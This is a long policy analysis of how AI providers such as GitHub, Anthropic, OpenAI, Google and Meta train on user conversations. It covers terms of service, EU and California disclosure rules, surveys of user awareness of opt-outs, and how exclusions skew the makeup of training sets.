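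GitHub's terms of service protect users who opt out less clearly than its announcement does. The revised terms, effective April 27, three days after the date in the announcement, add a Section J on AI. In it, users grant GitHub and its affiliates a license to collect their inputs and outputs and use them to develop, train and improve AI models. "Input" includes prompts, attachments, conversation history and "code in your workspace", and "output" means Copilot's responses and suggestions. The opt-out in Section J applies only to inputs and outputs, and a record that a user accepted a suggestion doesn't clearly fit either definition. GitHub's announcement, a blog post, says the program will use no interaction data at all from people who opt out, so users have to rely on that post for any interaction data that Section J doesn't cover.

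Microsoft, a GitHub affiliate, may use the data for its own AI models. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, a user's opt-out also applies to affiliates. The company also says it will not share the data with outside model providers. The contract is again narrower than the company's statement. It forbids giving inputs and outputs to those providers "for their own independent model training purposes", which leaves room for sharing them for other purposes.

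GitHub exempts Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise, and repositories owned by enterprises. The license in Section J does not apply to use under a customer agreement or a volume license. An employee may still use a personal Copilot plan on her employer's code. GitHub's exclusion of enterprise-owned repositories should cover many such cases, but Washington State University did not rely on it. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids using personal plans with the university's code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

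Opting out of Section J keeps a programmer's Copilot sessions out of training, but GitHub may still train on everything in her public repositories. Section D.4 of the terms gives GitHub and its affiliates a license to train on content that users post, and GitHub states that the Copilot opt-out does not apply to this license. Under the terms, users can protect stored code only by keeping the repository private.

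### Private code "at rest" and in use

Even private code is only partly protected. GitHub promises not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning in storage, and says it chose that phrase deliberately. When a programmer uses Copilot, it has to read some of her code to make a suggestion. That code becomes an input, which GitHub may train on unless she has opted out.

Suppose a programmer on the Pro plan keeps a small company's payroll software in a private repository of 200 files. She opens one file and asks Copilot to fix the overtime calculation. Copilot sends the model her question, the code around her cursor and perhaps parts of two related files. All of that is now eligible for training, as are the file names and the fix she accepts. The other files remain at rest. But if she works on the project with Copilot every day for a year, she may well open most of the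 200 files, and the terms don't limit how much of a private repository can become input. The promise therefore protects an active project much less than an abandoned one, which it protects almost completely.

Help Net Security's *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data* reported the distinction accurately, but a reader who saw only the phrase "private repositories at rest" could easily conclude that private code was safe.

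GitHub's license covers whatever Copilot receives, whether or not the user pasted it. Anthropic's policy is stricter for connected services such as Google Drive, because it covers their text only if the user copies it into the chat. It is not stricter elsewhere, since it also covers coding sessions and data from Claude for Chrome, which works inside the user's web browser.

### Longer storage from September 2026

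On August 28, GitHub (2026) announced another change, this one to how long it stores chats. No earlier than September 28, it would merge Copilot's website chat, its mobile app chat and its cloud agent, which carries out programming tasks on GitHub's servers, into one product. GitHub would then keep chat data from its website for the life of the account, as it already did with the agent's data, instead of for 28 days. Because September 28 was only the earliest date for the merger, the longer storage may have started later.

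The notice doesn't mention training or make any more conversations eligible for it. It could still matter for training, because a company can only train on conversations it still has. Under a 28-day limit, GitHub would have to copy a chat into a dataset within four weeks. If it stores chats for the life of the account, it could use the same chat years later to train a model that nobody had planned when the user wrote it.

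At Anthropic, a user who refuses training also gets the shorter storage period. GitHub's notice doesn't link storage time to the training choice. Users who refuse the merged product lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app.

### Doing nothing, and having already said no

Both companies adopted an opt-out default, but the changes differed most for people who ignored them. Anthropic eventually required Claude users to answer its pop-up before they could continue, which ensured that they had at least seen the question. If a Copilot user missed GitHub's announcement, their data became eligible for training on April 24, and they could keep working without ever learning of the change. GitHub's terms require 30 days' notice of important changes, either on its website or by email, and treat continued use after that as agreement. GitHub announced this change exactly 30 days before it took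 effect.

GitHub was more careful with people who had already refused data collection. Anyone who had turned off an older Copilot setting that let the company collect data for product improvement stayed out of training automatically. Anthropic had few such refusals to honor, since its old default already excluded chats from training. Customers who had chosen Claude for that reason had never needed to opt out. When Anthropic asked them to allow training, "yes" was already selected, so they had to change the selection to keep their chats excluded.

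Both companies said that the data would improve their models for everyone. GitHub expected more accurate and secure suggestions and better bug detection, and Anthropic expected gains in coding, analysis and reasoning. Anthropic also gave a safety reason: the data would help its systems detect scams and abuse, and make them less likely to flag harmless conversations. The old rule already allowed Anthropic to train its safety models on flagged chats, but these leave out the harmful conversations that the system missed and include few of the ordinary ones it needs to recognize as harmless. The safety argument is therefore reasonable, although it would justify collecting much less data than Anthropic does by drawing on every consumer account by default.

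Unlike Anthropic, GitHub also justified its change by saying that the new policy "aligns with established industry practices". This was true by March 2026, partly because Anthropic had become the last of the six companies in King's study to make training the default. BGR had already called training by default "the usual behavior" for such products. Each company that changes its default makes it easier for the next to present the same change as normal, whatever its actual reasons.

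### GitHub's evidence from Microsoft employees

GitHub cited a result to support its case, unlike Anthropic in its announcement. It said it had trained models on interaction data from Microsoft employees over the previous year and had seen "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". The acceptance rate is the share of Copilot's suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub did not give figures, name the languages or describe the models it had compared. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* repeated the finding without adding numbers. GitHub said it would also start using its own employees' data.

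An earlier GitHub post, from November 2025, gives a better idea of why such data might help. It describes a model for "next edit suggestions", which predicts the next change a programmer will want to make. The team first trained it on pull requests, the packages of finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model avoided unfinished code, too often suggested nothing and did worse than a general model with no special training. A pull request records the finished changes but not the false starts, the order of the edits or the moments when it was right to leave the code alone.

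The team then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and a model trained on those sessions was the first to beat the general models. This is good evidence that a model can learn things from a record of people at work that it cannot learn from finished code. It is weaker evidence for collecting data from every individual account by default, because the sessions came from volunteers and the team found that a smaller set of high-quality sessions produced better models than a larger, less carefully chosen one. GitHub could reply that its own volunteers don't represent hobbyists, students and freelancers, and that it needs a large pool to choose well from. Both points are plausible, but a result from Microsoft employees cannot confirm either.

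That post does include acceptance rates, but they are hard to interpret. GitHub tested each new release against the model then in use. Acceptance rose by 10% with the April 2025 release, 23.2% with the May release and 26.5% with the November release. But the November model also showed 24.5% fewer suggestions. If the acceptance rate counts only the suggestions that people saw, they accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions in total. For the May release, the same calculation gives almost no change. The newer models may still have been better, because programmers had complained of too many suggestions and hid fewer of them after each release. But most of the increase in acceptance could have come from Copilot withholding low-confidence suggestions.

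In *The road to better completions*, which is about a different Copilot model, GitHub itself warns that focusing on acceptance rates can favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted code people keep, but its March 2026 announcement mentions only acceptance.

Even complete figures for those releases would not isolate the effect of user data. For the November model, GitHub also shortened the prompts, filtered its training data, added synthetic examples and adjusted the training settings. Measuring the effect would require comparing two models that differ only in whether their training included the newly eligible conversations, and neither GitHub nor Anthropic has published such a comparison. GitHub seems well placed to make one, because it trains dozens of candidate models a month and tries the most promising on a small share of live requests.

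Comparing Claude models from before and after October 2025 would be even less informative, because successive versions differ in many ways and nobody outside Anthropic knows when the new data entered training. If Anthropic used the chats only at the start of an 18-to-24-month development cycle, the first models trained on them would not appear until 2027. If it used them for fine-tuning near the end of a cycle, people could have been using such a model within months of pressing "Accept".

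## What developers disclose about the user data they train on

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Most cards include a short passage on training data, so they are the obvious place to check whether a company trained the model on user data, as its terms allow.

OpenAI's system cards have become less informative about training on user data. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists public internet text, data from partners and "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This names users as a source but groups them with paid trainers and gives no proportions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information, without disclosing that OpenAI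 trains on conversations. The card has more detail on testing with conversations, since OpenAI based several safety tests on difficult examples from "production data", meaning real use of its products.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists data from "Claude users who have opted in" among the training sources, alongside web pages, purchased data and the work of paid contractors. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the passage. "Opted in" was accurate before Anthropic changed its default, but the passage doesn't include the number of chats used.

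In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the think tank Open Future examined what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. It concluded that none of these disclosures came close to the detail that European law has required since August 2025.

### Two questions on a European form

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or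 €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

The form has a section on user data with two yes-or-no questions. The company must state whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model, and whether it trained on data from users of its other products. If it used data from other products, it must describe those products in general terms. It also marks whether the data was text, images, video or audio.

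The section has no field for the number of conversations, the tiers they came from or the stage of training. According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the form covers every stage from pre-training to the final adjustments to a model's behavior, so a "Yes" could refer to any of those stages.

Elsewhere on the form, companies report the total size of their training data, but only by choosing one of three bands. For text, the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens. If a company trained on exactly that much text and its users' conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, a million conversations would make up 0.01% of the total, and a billion would make up 10%. The company would give the same answers in both cases. It may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of its size estimate, which would presumably include a collection of chats that grows every day.

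### What the companies answered

In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries after enforcement began in August, and another 46 models that appeared to need one. The lab says the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance.

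OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI answered "No" to whether it trained on user interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The "No" is misleading on its own, because the public had not yet had any conversations with GPT-6 Astra to train on. OpenAI apparently counts chats with earlier models as data from other products.

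The "Yes" is the more important answer, because the question is whether OpenAI used such data to train this particular model. OpenAI's explanation is less definite and uses the language of its terms, saying that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI marked all four kinds of data, including images, which is consistent with the confirmed case in which ChatGPT users' images were in its training and testing systems.

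The dates in OpenAI's summary also suggest how quickly new material can reach a model. OpenAI's web crawler collected data until about May 2026, but some training data is from as late as August 6, four weeks before the release. That later data must have come from another source. It could be conversations, but it could also be synthetic text, partners' data or the work of paid professionals, all of which OpenAI lists as sources.

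Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, answers "Yes" to both questions. It lists chats and coding sessions from people who sent feedback or otherwise allowed training, and marks this data as text only. It adds that Anthropic may use data from employees who work with internal versions of its models, which could explain how the company had interactions with Opus 5 before the release. The summary also lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text. None of the other companies comes closer to naming a training stage, but Anthropic doesn't state whether those prompts came from users or paid workers.

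Meta also answered "Yes" to both in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Muse Spark. Muse Spark went on the market in April, and its training data runs up to June, so Meta could have trained a later version on conversations with the model itself. The summary describes the sources only as "Data from 1st party services like Facebook and Instagram", without specifying whether that means posts, chats or both. On a separate page about its training data, Meta does list people's interactions with its AI features.

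Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the company uses data from its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", to train AI models. The summary covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from a model released in November 2025 to later ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes this grouping because it hides which data went into which model. The objection is especially strong for chats, since models released months apart could have been trained on entirely different sets of them.

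Microsoft's disclosure is easy to misread in the same way as OpenAI's. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* states, "User interaction data from the model itself is not used", which does not rule out data from other Microsoft products. Elsewhere, Microsoft says it uses consumer data from Copilot, Bing and its news service MSN to help train the models in Copilot, and uses enterprise customers' data only with their permission.

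Developers' answers vary. Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI answered "Yes" on user data, while SpeakLeash, Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative answered "No" for their language models. Readers can therefore use the form to distinguish a model trained on user data from one trained without it, but Maynard cautions that the companies supply all this information themselves and nobody audits it.

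| Developer and model | User data named | Amount given | Stage given | Effect on the model given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | In the EU summary, yes: ChatGPT and Codex. In the system card's training passage, no | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Yes: chats, coding sessions and employees' use | No | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family (July 2026) | Yes: chats with Gemini Apps | No | No | No |
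| Meta, Muse Spark (July 2026) | Yes: Facebook and Instagram; a separate page adds its AI features | No | No | No |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 (undated) | Interactions with this model ruled out; a separate page names Copilot, Bing and MSN | No | No | No |

In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta state that user data went into specific models, which the terms alone do not establish. Google refers only to "AI models" in general. The documents give weak support to the division between tiers, since OpenAI limits its statement to "individuals" and Microsoft sets enterprise data apart. None of the companies discloses here how many eligible conversations it selected, how it chose them or what the model learned from them. Meta comes closest to describing an effect when it writes that people's interactions allow "continuous improvement of AI features", but this is an aim, and Meta gives no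 measurement.

The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each received a C and a D+. The scores for the user-data sections are less persuasive. The lab's report *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's section 86% for transparency and 100% for usefulness. Its report *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's only 45% and 50%, partly because Anthropic doesn't list the services that collected the data. Meta names two services, as the form requires, but someone who wants to know whether her chats could be in the model learns more from Anthropic, which at least specifies chats, coding sessions and feedback.

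### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires AI companies to publicly document the training data for models released since 2022. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, companies must disclose, among other things, the sources or owners of their datasets, the number and types of data points, when they collected the data and when they first used it. They must also disclose whether the datasets include aggregate consumer information (information combined from many people). They may give general ranges for the numbers and a "high-level summary" of the sources.

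None of those items is specifically about conversations with a chatbot. Meta doesn't name the law on its training-data page, but the page's twelve headings closely follow the law's requirements, and none is about conversations either. A company could mention chats under data sources or personal information, as Meta does, but the law does not require a direct yes or no, as the European form does. But AB 2013 does require dates and quantities for the datasets, which the European form does not request for user data. A company that answered fully and listed its chats as a separate dataset would reveal roughly how many it had used and since when.

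The published answers fall far short of that. Johnston quotes Anthropic's AB 2013 filing as including "opted-in user contributions" among the data it collects "on an ongoing basis". "Opted-in" fits the older models that the filing covers, but it is misleading for any model trained on chats collected under the newer default. Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers far too low. Anthropic's own European summary supports him, since it lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for Claude Opus 5.

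Meta puts its training data from all sources combined at "trillions of tokens." It doesn't say when it first used the data, explaining that it adds new data continuously.

Johnston suspects that Claude wrote Anthropic's filing, because an AI detector classified all of it as machine-written and the file's title still contains the word "DRAFT". His stronger complaint is that Anthropic often gives answers that would be true of any company, such as that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present". He finds the OpenAI and xAI filings similarly vague, and thinks Anthropic's might be the best of the three.

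xAI has gone further and sued to block enforcement of AB 2013. It argues that the law compels speech and therefore violates the First Amendment. The case was still pending when Johnston wrote, in the spring of 2026. xAI's European summary makes its position harder to understand, because there the company did disclose, in a standard public form, that it had trained Grok 4.5 on user data. It might reply that a right not to speak doesn't depend on how harmless the statement is.

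### Reasons for saying little

Developers usually keep disclosures brief because their mixture of training data is a trade secret. They spend heavily on learning which data improves a model, and a competitor could copy a published mixture without that expense. Maynard describes the European form as a compromise between transparency and the protection of trade secrets, which explains its wide size bands. Johnston, a harsh critic of the filings, also accepts that companies have competitive reasons to withhold their exact sources.

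Providers also have a good security reason to keep their rules for selecting conversations private. Someone who knew the rules could write chats designed to pass the filters and plant errors in a later model.

Before the form existed, the think tank Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information the public has legitimate reasons to want. That seems right for user data. A company could disclose that conversations made up less than 1% of a model's training text, or that it used them only in fine-tuning, without revealing how it filtered them or what it combined them with. Competitors already assume that the large chatbot companies train on chats. A developer might object that even a rough share would show rivals how much real conversations are worth. This is probably true, but AB 2013 already calls for numbers in general ranges.

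The European form may cover conversations only briefly because the Commission designed it largely for copyright purposes. Mishcon de Reya explains that the form should help rights holders identify the types of content a company used and check whether the company respected their objections. The firm notes that the questions about user data also help people exercise their data protection rights, but that the form otherwise includes little on data protection. The AI Accountability Lab found that companies rarely explain how they keep up with requests from people exercising their rights.

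Someone like Dana, who turned off training in April, has rights concerning her own conversations, but the disclosures describe products. OpenAI's summary confirms that user data went into GPT-6 Astra, subject to "privacy settings, controls, user requests and opt-outs". She can't find out from it whether OpenAI had selected her landlord's letter for training before she changed the setting.

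## Whether users know about the setting and use it

Providers can train on conversations from most consumer accounts until the user finds a setting and turns it off. This default respects people's wishes only if those who object know about the setting. Researchers have surveyed people about what they find acceptable and what they know.

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users a series of vignettes, short invented scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. Every vignette used the same sentences with seven blanks:

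- who received the conversations;
- where the recipient was based;
- the purpose;
- which conversations the recipient got;
- whether anyone had asked the user for consent beforehand, merely informed her, or not told her;
- whether the conversations were anonymized;
- whether personally identifying details had been removed.

The team filled each blank at random. In one vignette, a big US tech company might receive someone's health conversations to train future AI models without telling that person. Each participant rated 30 vignettes for how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them, which gave 9,000 ratings of each kind. Because the blanks varied independently, the team could estimate each one's effect separately.

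| Change in the vignette | Appropriateness, in points out of 100 | Concern, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, rather than asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User informed, rather than asked for consent | −0.4 (no clear effect) | +0.2 (no clear effect) |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.4 | +1.1 (no clear effect) |
| Purpose: training future AI models, rather than improving users' experience | −0.4 (no clear effect) | +0.5 (no clear effect) |
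| Recipient: a big tech company, rather than a hospital | +1.3 (no clear effect) | +0.2 (no clear effect) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that people care more about the procedure than about the recipient or the purpose. Their figures fit that conclusion, but even the procedure made little difference. The estimated rating for a hospital improving people's experience with AI was about 41 when consent was requested, conversations were anonymized and personal details were removed. That is still below the neutral point of 50, and without any of the three safeguards the estimate falls to about 34. The country made no detectable difference, although the appropriateness figures for location repeat two of the figures for recipients, probably because of a copying error.

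The results also give little support to the idea that asking people for consent is better than informing them. Users objected to not being told, but rated being informed almost the same as being asked. One reason may be that the vignettes never stated whether the user had agreed. They also described conversations being sent to a recipient, whereas a provider that trains on its own users' chats already has them.

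### Two kinds of ignorance

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 UK adults for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). They then analyzed answers from 906 people who used a chatbot at least weekly, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. When asked whether their data could be used to improve a model, 35.8% knew that it could, 53.8% did not know, and 10.5% believed that it was not used.

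Only 14.1% knew they could opt out of training, and 76.5% were not sure whether there was an opt-out. While 324 people knew about training, only 128 knew about the opt-out. Even if all 128 were among the 324, about three in five of the people who knew about training did not know they could stop it. Dana, who found the switch and turned it off, would have been in a small minority.

The British figures are more than two years old, and awareness may have risen. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* is more recent but less reliable. The company questioned 1,944 American adults from an online panel between June 17 and 27, 2026, and found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The British and American percentages are similar but not directly comparable, because the American sample included people who don't use chatbots, and it's harder to know what most chatbots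 do by default than to know that training is possible. DuckDuckGo also sells privacy products and uses the results to promote its own chat service, Duck.ai.

People can be well informed about training if it gets enough publicity. The Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany in June 2025, shortly after Meta began training on Europeans' personal data, according to PPC Land. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans. Meta's own notices can't fully account for this awareness, since only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email, according to Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*.

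The German survey is also the clearest on what people want. MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) reports that only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, while 66% opposed it. However, noyb, a privacy group that disputes the legality of Meta's training, commissioned the survey. The question was also about personal data on social networks, and people may feel differently about an AI chat in which they asked for a recipe.

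### Finding the switch

Someone who knows about the opt-out still has to find it. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, criticizes the opt-outs as deliberately complex. In Grok, for example, the user had to open Settings, then "Privacy and Safety", then "Data sharing and personalization", then "Grok". A path this long will stop some people from opting out, but it doesn't prove that the complexity is deliberate, since large products tend to have crowded menus.

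The menus also contain many other privacy controls. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) uses documentation collected in October 2026 for 30 AI products from 18 companies. It sorts the controls into 32 candidate types, each of which stops or limits some use of data or some behavior of the AI. A user who wants to stop training has to work out which control does that, and may mistake switching off memory or hiding a chat from the history for the right one.

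Opting out of training in Gemini also makes it harder to keep a chat history. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes a comparison of the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting generally stops Google from saving chats, which makes it hard to return to a half-finished draft or a long-running question. A user may therefore leave the setting on to keep her history, even if she doesn't want to contribute to training. Christakis recommends separating the two choices, so that people could keep their full history with training off.

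### How many people opt out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub publish no opt-out rates for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The companies must record the setting to honor it, so they could presumably count how many people have changed it. Anthropic's figure would be especially informative, because its 2025 pop-up made existing users answer before they could continue.

A survey of people who use chatbots for emotional support is a rough substitute. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 354 American adults who did this at least monthly. Each participant evaluated four of nine privacy controls, so about 157 people would have seen each control on average. Of those who saw the training opt-out, 14%, or only about 22 people, said they had used it in emotional conversations. The wording also fits this control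 poorly, because a training opt-out usually covers a whole account, and someone who had changed it long ago for another reason might have answered either way.

The same survey suggests why so few people use the opt-out. Many participants were confused about how training works, and one did not know whether training would affect only her own chatbot or everyone's. Others understood the control but doubted that it would work. "I fear my personal words will be used with other AI sessions," one wrote. The opt-out ranked last of the nine controls for how protected it made people feel. Its odds of a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. Kwesi and colleagues describe this as a decrease in perceived protection, but the comparison is with deletion, which people liked, so the opt-out may still have reassured them more than having no control.

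Cursor is the only provider with a published rate, and it is much higher. Cursor's *Security* page states that "More than 50% of all Cursor users have privacy mode enabled," which keeps their code out of training. But the page also says that Cursor forces the setting on by default for anyone who belongs to a team, so the figure includes people who never made the choice.

How much this matters depends on the share of Cursor users who are in teams, which the page doesn't give. If team members were 20% of users and all had the setting on, an overall rate of 50% would mean that 37.5% of the other users had turned it on. If team members were 40% of users, that rate would be only about 17%. The 50% figure may also be out of date, since Willison (2025) already cited it in the blog post *11th May 2025*. Even an accurate rate for individuals would be weak evidence about ChatGPT users, since programmers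 are used to configuring their tools and often work on code that belongs to someone else.

### What one platform's default did

A recent study of websites gives a better idea of how much defaults matter. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists what automated crawlers may collect, and a site can use it to refuse AI training. The site's owner may write this file, but often the company that hosts the site or provides its software does.

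For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled about 3.4 million reachable Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. He matched their files against the templates of hosting companies and other platforms to find out who had set each opt-out. Depending on the country, 0.7% to 3.8% of listed sites had an opt-out. When a platform set it by default, 60% to 95% of the platform's sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

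The clearest case is Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its default settings allow search engines to use a shop's pages but refuse AI training. In archived copies of 25 shops' files, the line refusing training appeared in 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it everywhere at once. By October, about 60% of Czech and 62% of Slovak Shoptet shops had the line, and about 1% had one that permitted all uses. Shoptet's template accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%.

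These shares are probably too high for the two countries as a whole. Lawenda took his lists from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which misses many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, platform defaults accounted for only 30% of opt-outs, compared with 71% on his Slovak list.

The study is good evidence that most people leave a setting of this kind alone, so whoever chooses the default largely determines the result. This very likely applies to chat settings too, but the percentages themselves don't. Many shop owners may not know that their site has a robots.txt file, whereas Claude users at least had to answer a pop-up. More people might also make the effort to protect conversations about illness or debt, which are more personal than a product page. The percentages also don't reliably measure the effect of a default, because Lawenda identified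 each platform from the same file that carries the opt-out. He therefore describes his results as associations.

Shoptet's default is also the opposite of the chatbot companies' defaults, because it refuses training for people who do nothing. Lawenda notes that it is legally open whether such a refusal counts as the site owner's decision. The same doubt applies to the permission that OpenAI selected in advance for its users.

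### Reading a switch that nobody touched

A provider could argue that people who leave training on do not mind it, and some evidence supports this. Tran and colleagues also asked participants whether they would give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalized answers. Their average willingness was 63 out of 100, above neutral, compared with 17 for access to their email. Nearly half of the participants had asked ChatGPT for health advice, although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 58% said they were uncomfortable with training on their conversations, and the other 42% did not.

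Personalization benefits the user directly, while training mainly benefits the company and its future users, so users' willingness to allow personalization is weak evidence that they would allow training. People may also tell a chatbot about their health because they need an answer, even if they would rather the company not train on the conversation.

In Britain in 2024, only about one in seven regular users knew that they could opt out, so ignorance explains most of the inaction there better than a deliberate choice does. Some people have never thought about how much they share. In interviews for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that taking part, and using a panel for managing private details in their prompts, had made them think more about privacy. One said of the amount of data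 they had been sharing, "I had never really thought of it before."

The fact that people don't know about the setting doesn't show what they would choose if they did. The surveys suggest that many would refuse, but expressing discomfort in a survey is easier than changing a setting, so the surveys probably overstate how many would opt out.

People protect themselves in ways they understand. Kwesi and colleagues showed some participants a button for deleting single conversations, and 46% of them had used one. In the British survey, about half of the people who used chatbots at work said they never entered sensitive information or always redacted it. Given these habits, indifference to privacy probably doesn't explain why people leave the training setting unchanged, though indifference to training might. Many of the people who valued privacy controls were worried about a partner or relative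 reading their chats, which opting out of training doesn't prevent.

Others may know about training and dislike it but still not opt out, because they expect the setting to do nothing. In the same study, 59 of the 354 participants believed that no privacy control could meaningfully protect them. "Protection is just a word, not a guarantee," one wrote. Better notices would not persuade these users to opt out, because they have no reason to believe the provider.

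None of these studies compared what the same people knew about the training setting, what they wanted and how they had set it. A provider could do this by surveying a random sample of its users and, with their permission, checking their settings. Until one does, the number of users who leave training on, even if a company published it, would be a poor measure of how many agree to training.

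## Which conversations reach the training set and which do not

Few people seem to turn training off, but even a few opt-outs can change what a model learns from if those people use the chatbot differently from everyone else. The same goes for every other rule that keeps conversations out. The size of the effect can be worked out by calculating each group's share of the training set:

> group's share = (its conversations × chance of being eligible × chance of surviving filters and sampling) ÷ (the same product, added up over all groups)

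Suppose a provider handles 2,000 conversations. Free users opt out of training for 10% of their conversations and paid individuals for 40% of theirs, while the provider excludes all conversations from business customers. It filters and samples all eligible conversations in the same way.

| Invented example | Free | Paid individual | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
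| Share of traffic | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Chance of being eligible | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Eligible conversations | 900 | 180 | 0 |
| Share of training set | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Rated conversations | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Share of rated set | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

Free conversations make up half of the traffic but 83% of the training set. Paid individuals opt out four times as often as free users, but their share still rises slightly, from 15% to 17%, because business conversations are missing from the training set, which raises the share of all others.

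The last two rows assume that users rate 1% of free conversations and 2% of paid ones, and that a rating makes a conversation eligible despite an opt-out, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic. Opt-outs then stop mattering, and the paid share more than doubles. A provider that fine-tunes on all eligible conversations and takes its reward signal from the rated ones would be training on two different mixtures of users. (The example assumes that no business user rates anything. Anthropic's terms would let in some of those conversations too.)

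Opt-outs change the mix of conversations in the training set only when groups opt out at different rates. If free and paid users each withheld half their conversations, the training set would shrink, but the ratio of free to paid conversations would stay the same. The opt-out rate has to count conversations rather than users, because heavy users contribute more of them. If 10 of 100 free users opt out and each has four times as many conversations as each of the others, the training set loses 31% of free users' conversations.

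Later filtering, such as removing near-duplicates, can change the shares again. If such a filter removed 30% of the invented provider's free conversations and 10% of its paid ones, the paid share would rise from 17% to about 20%.

### The direction of each filter

| Filter | What the training set probably has too little of | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Work inside organizations; automated tasks | Measured in usage data |
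| Region | Languages and local needs of places where more people opt out | Countries' uses differ measurably; the effect on training is inferred |
| Age | Schoolwork and other teenage use, at providers that exclude minors | Inferred |
| Privacy concern | People who know about the setting and have something to protect | Inferred |
| Deletion | Conversations that users regret | Inferred |
| Temporary chats | Sensitive one-off questions | Inferred |
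| Removal of personal details | Text that depends on names, places or an unusual life history | Inferred |
| Willingness to rate | In rated data, people with mild opinions | Inferred |

"Measured" here means that researchers have compared usage that passes the filter with usage that does not. Nobody outside the companies has measured these effects in a training set.

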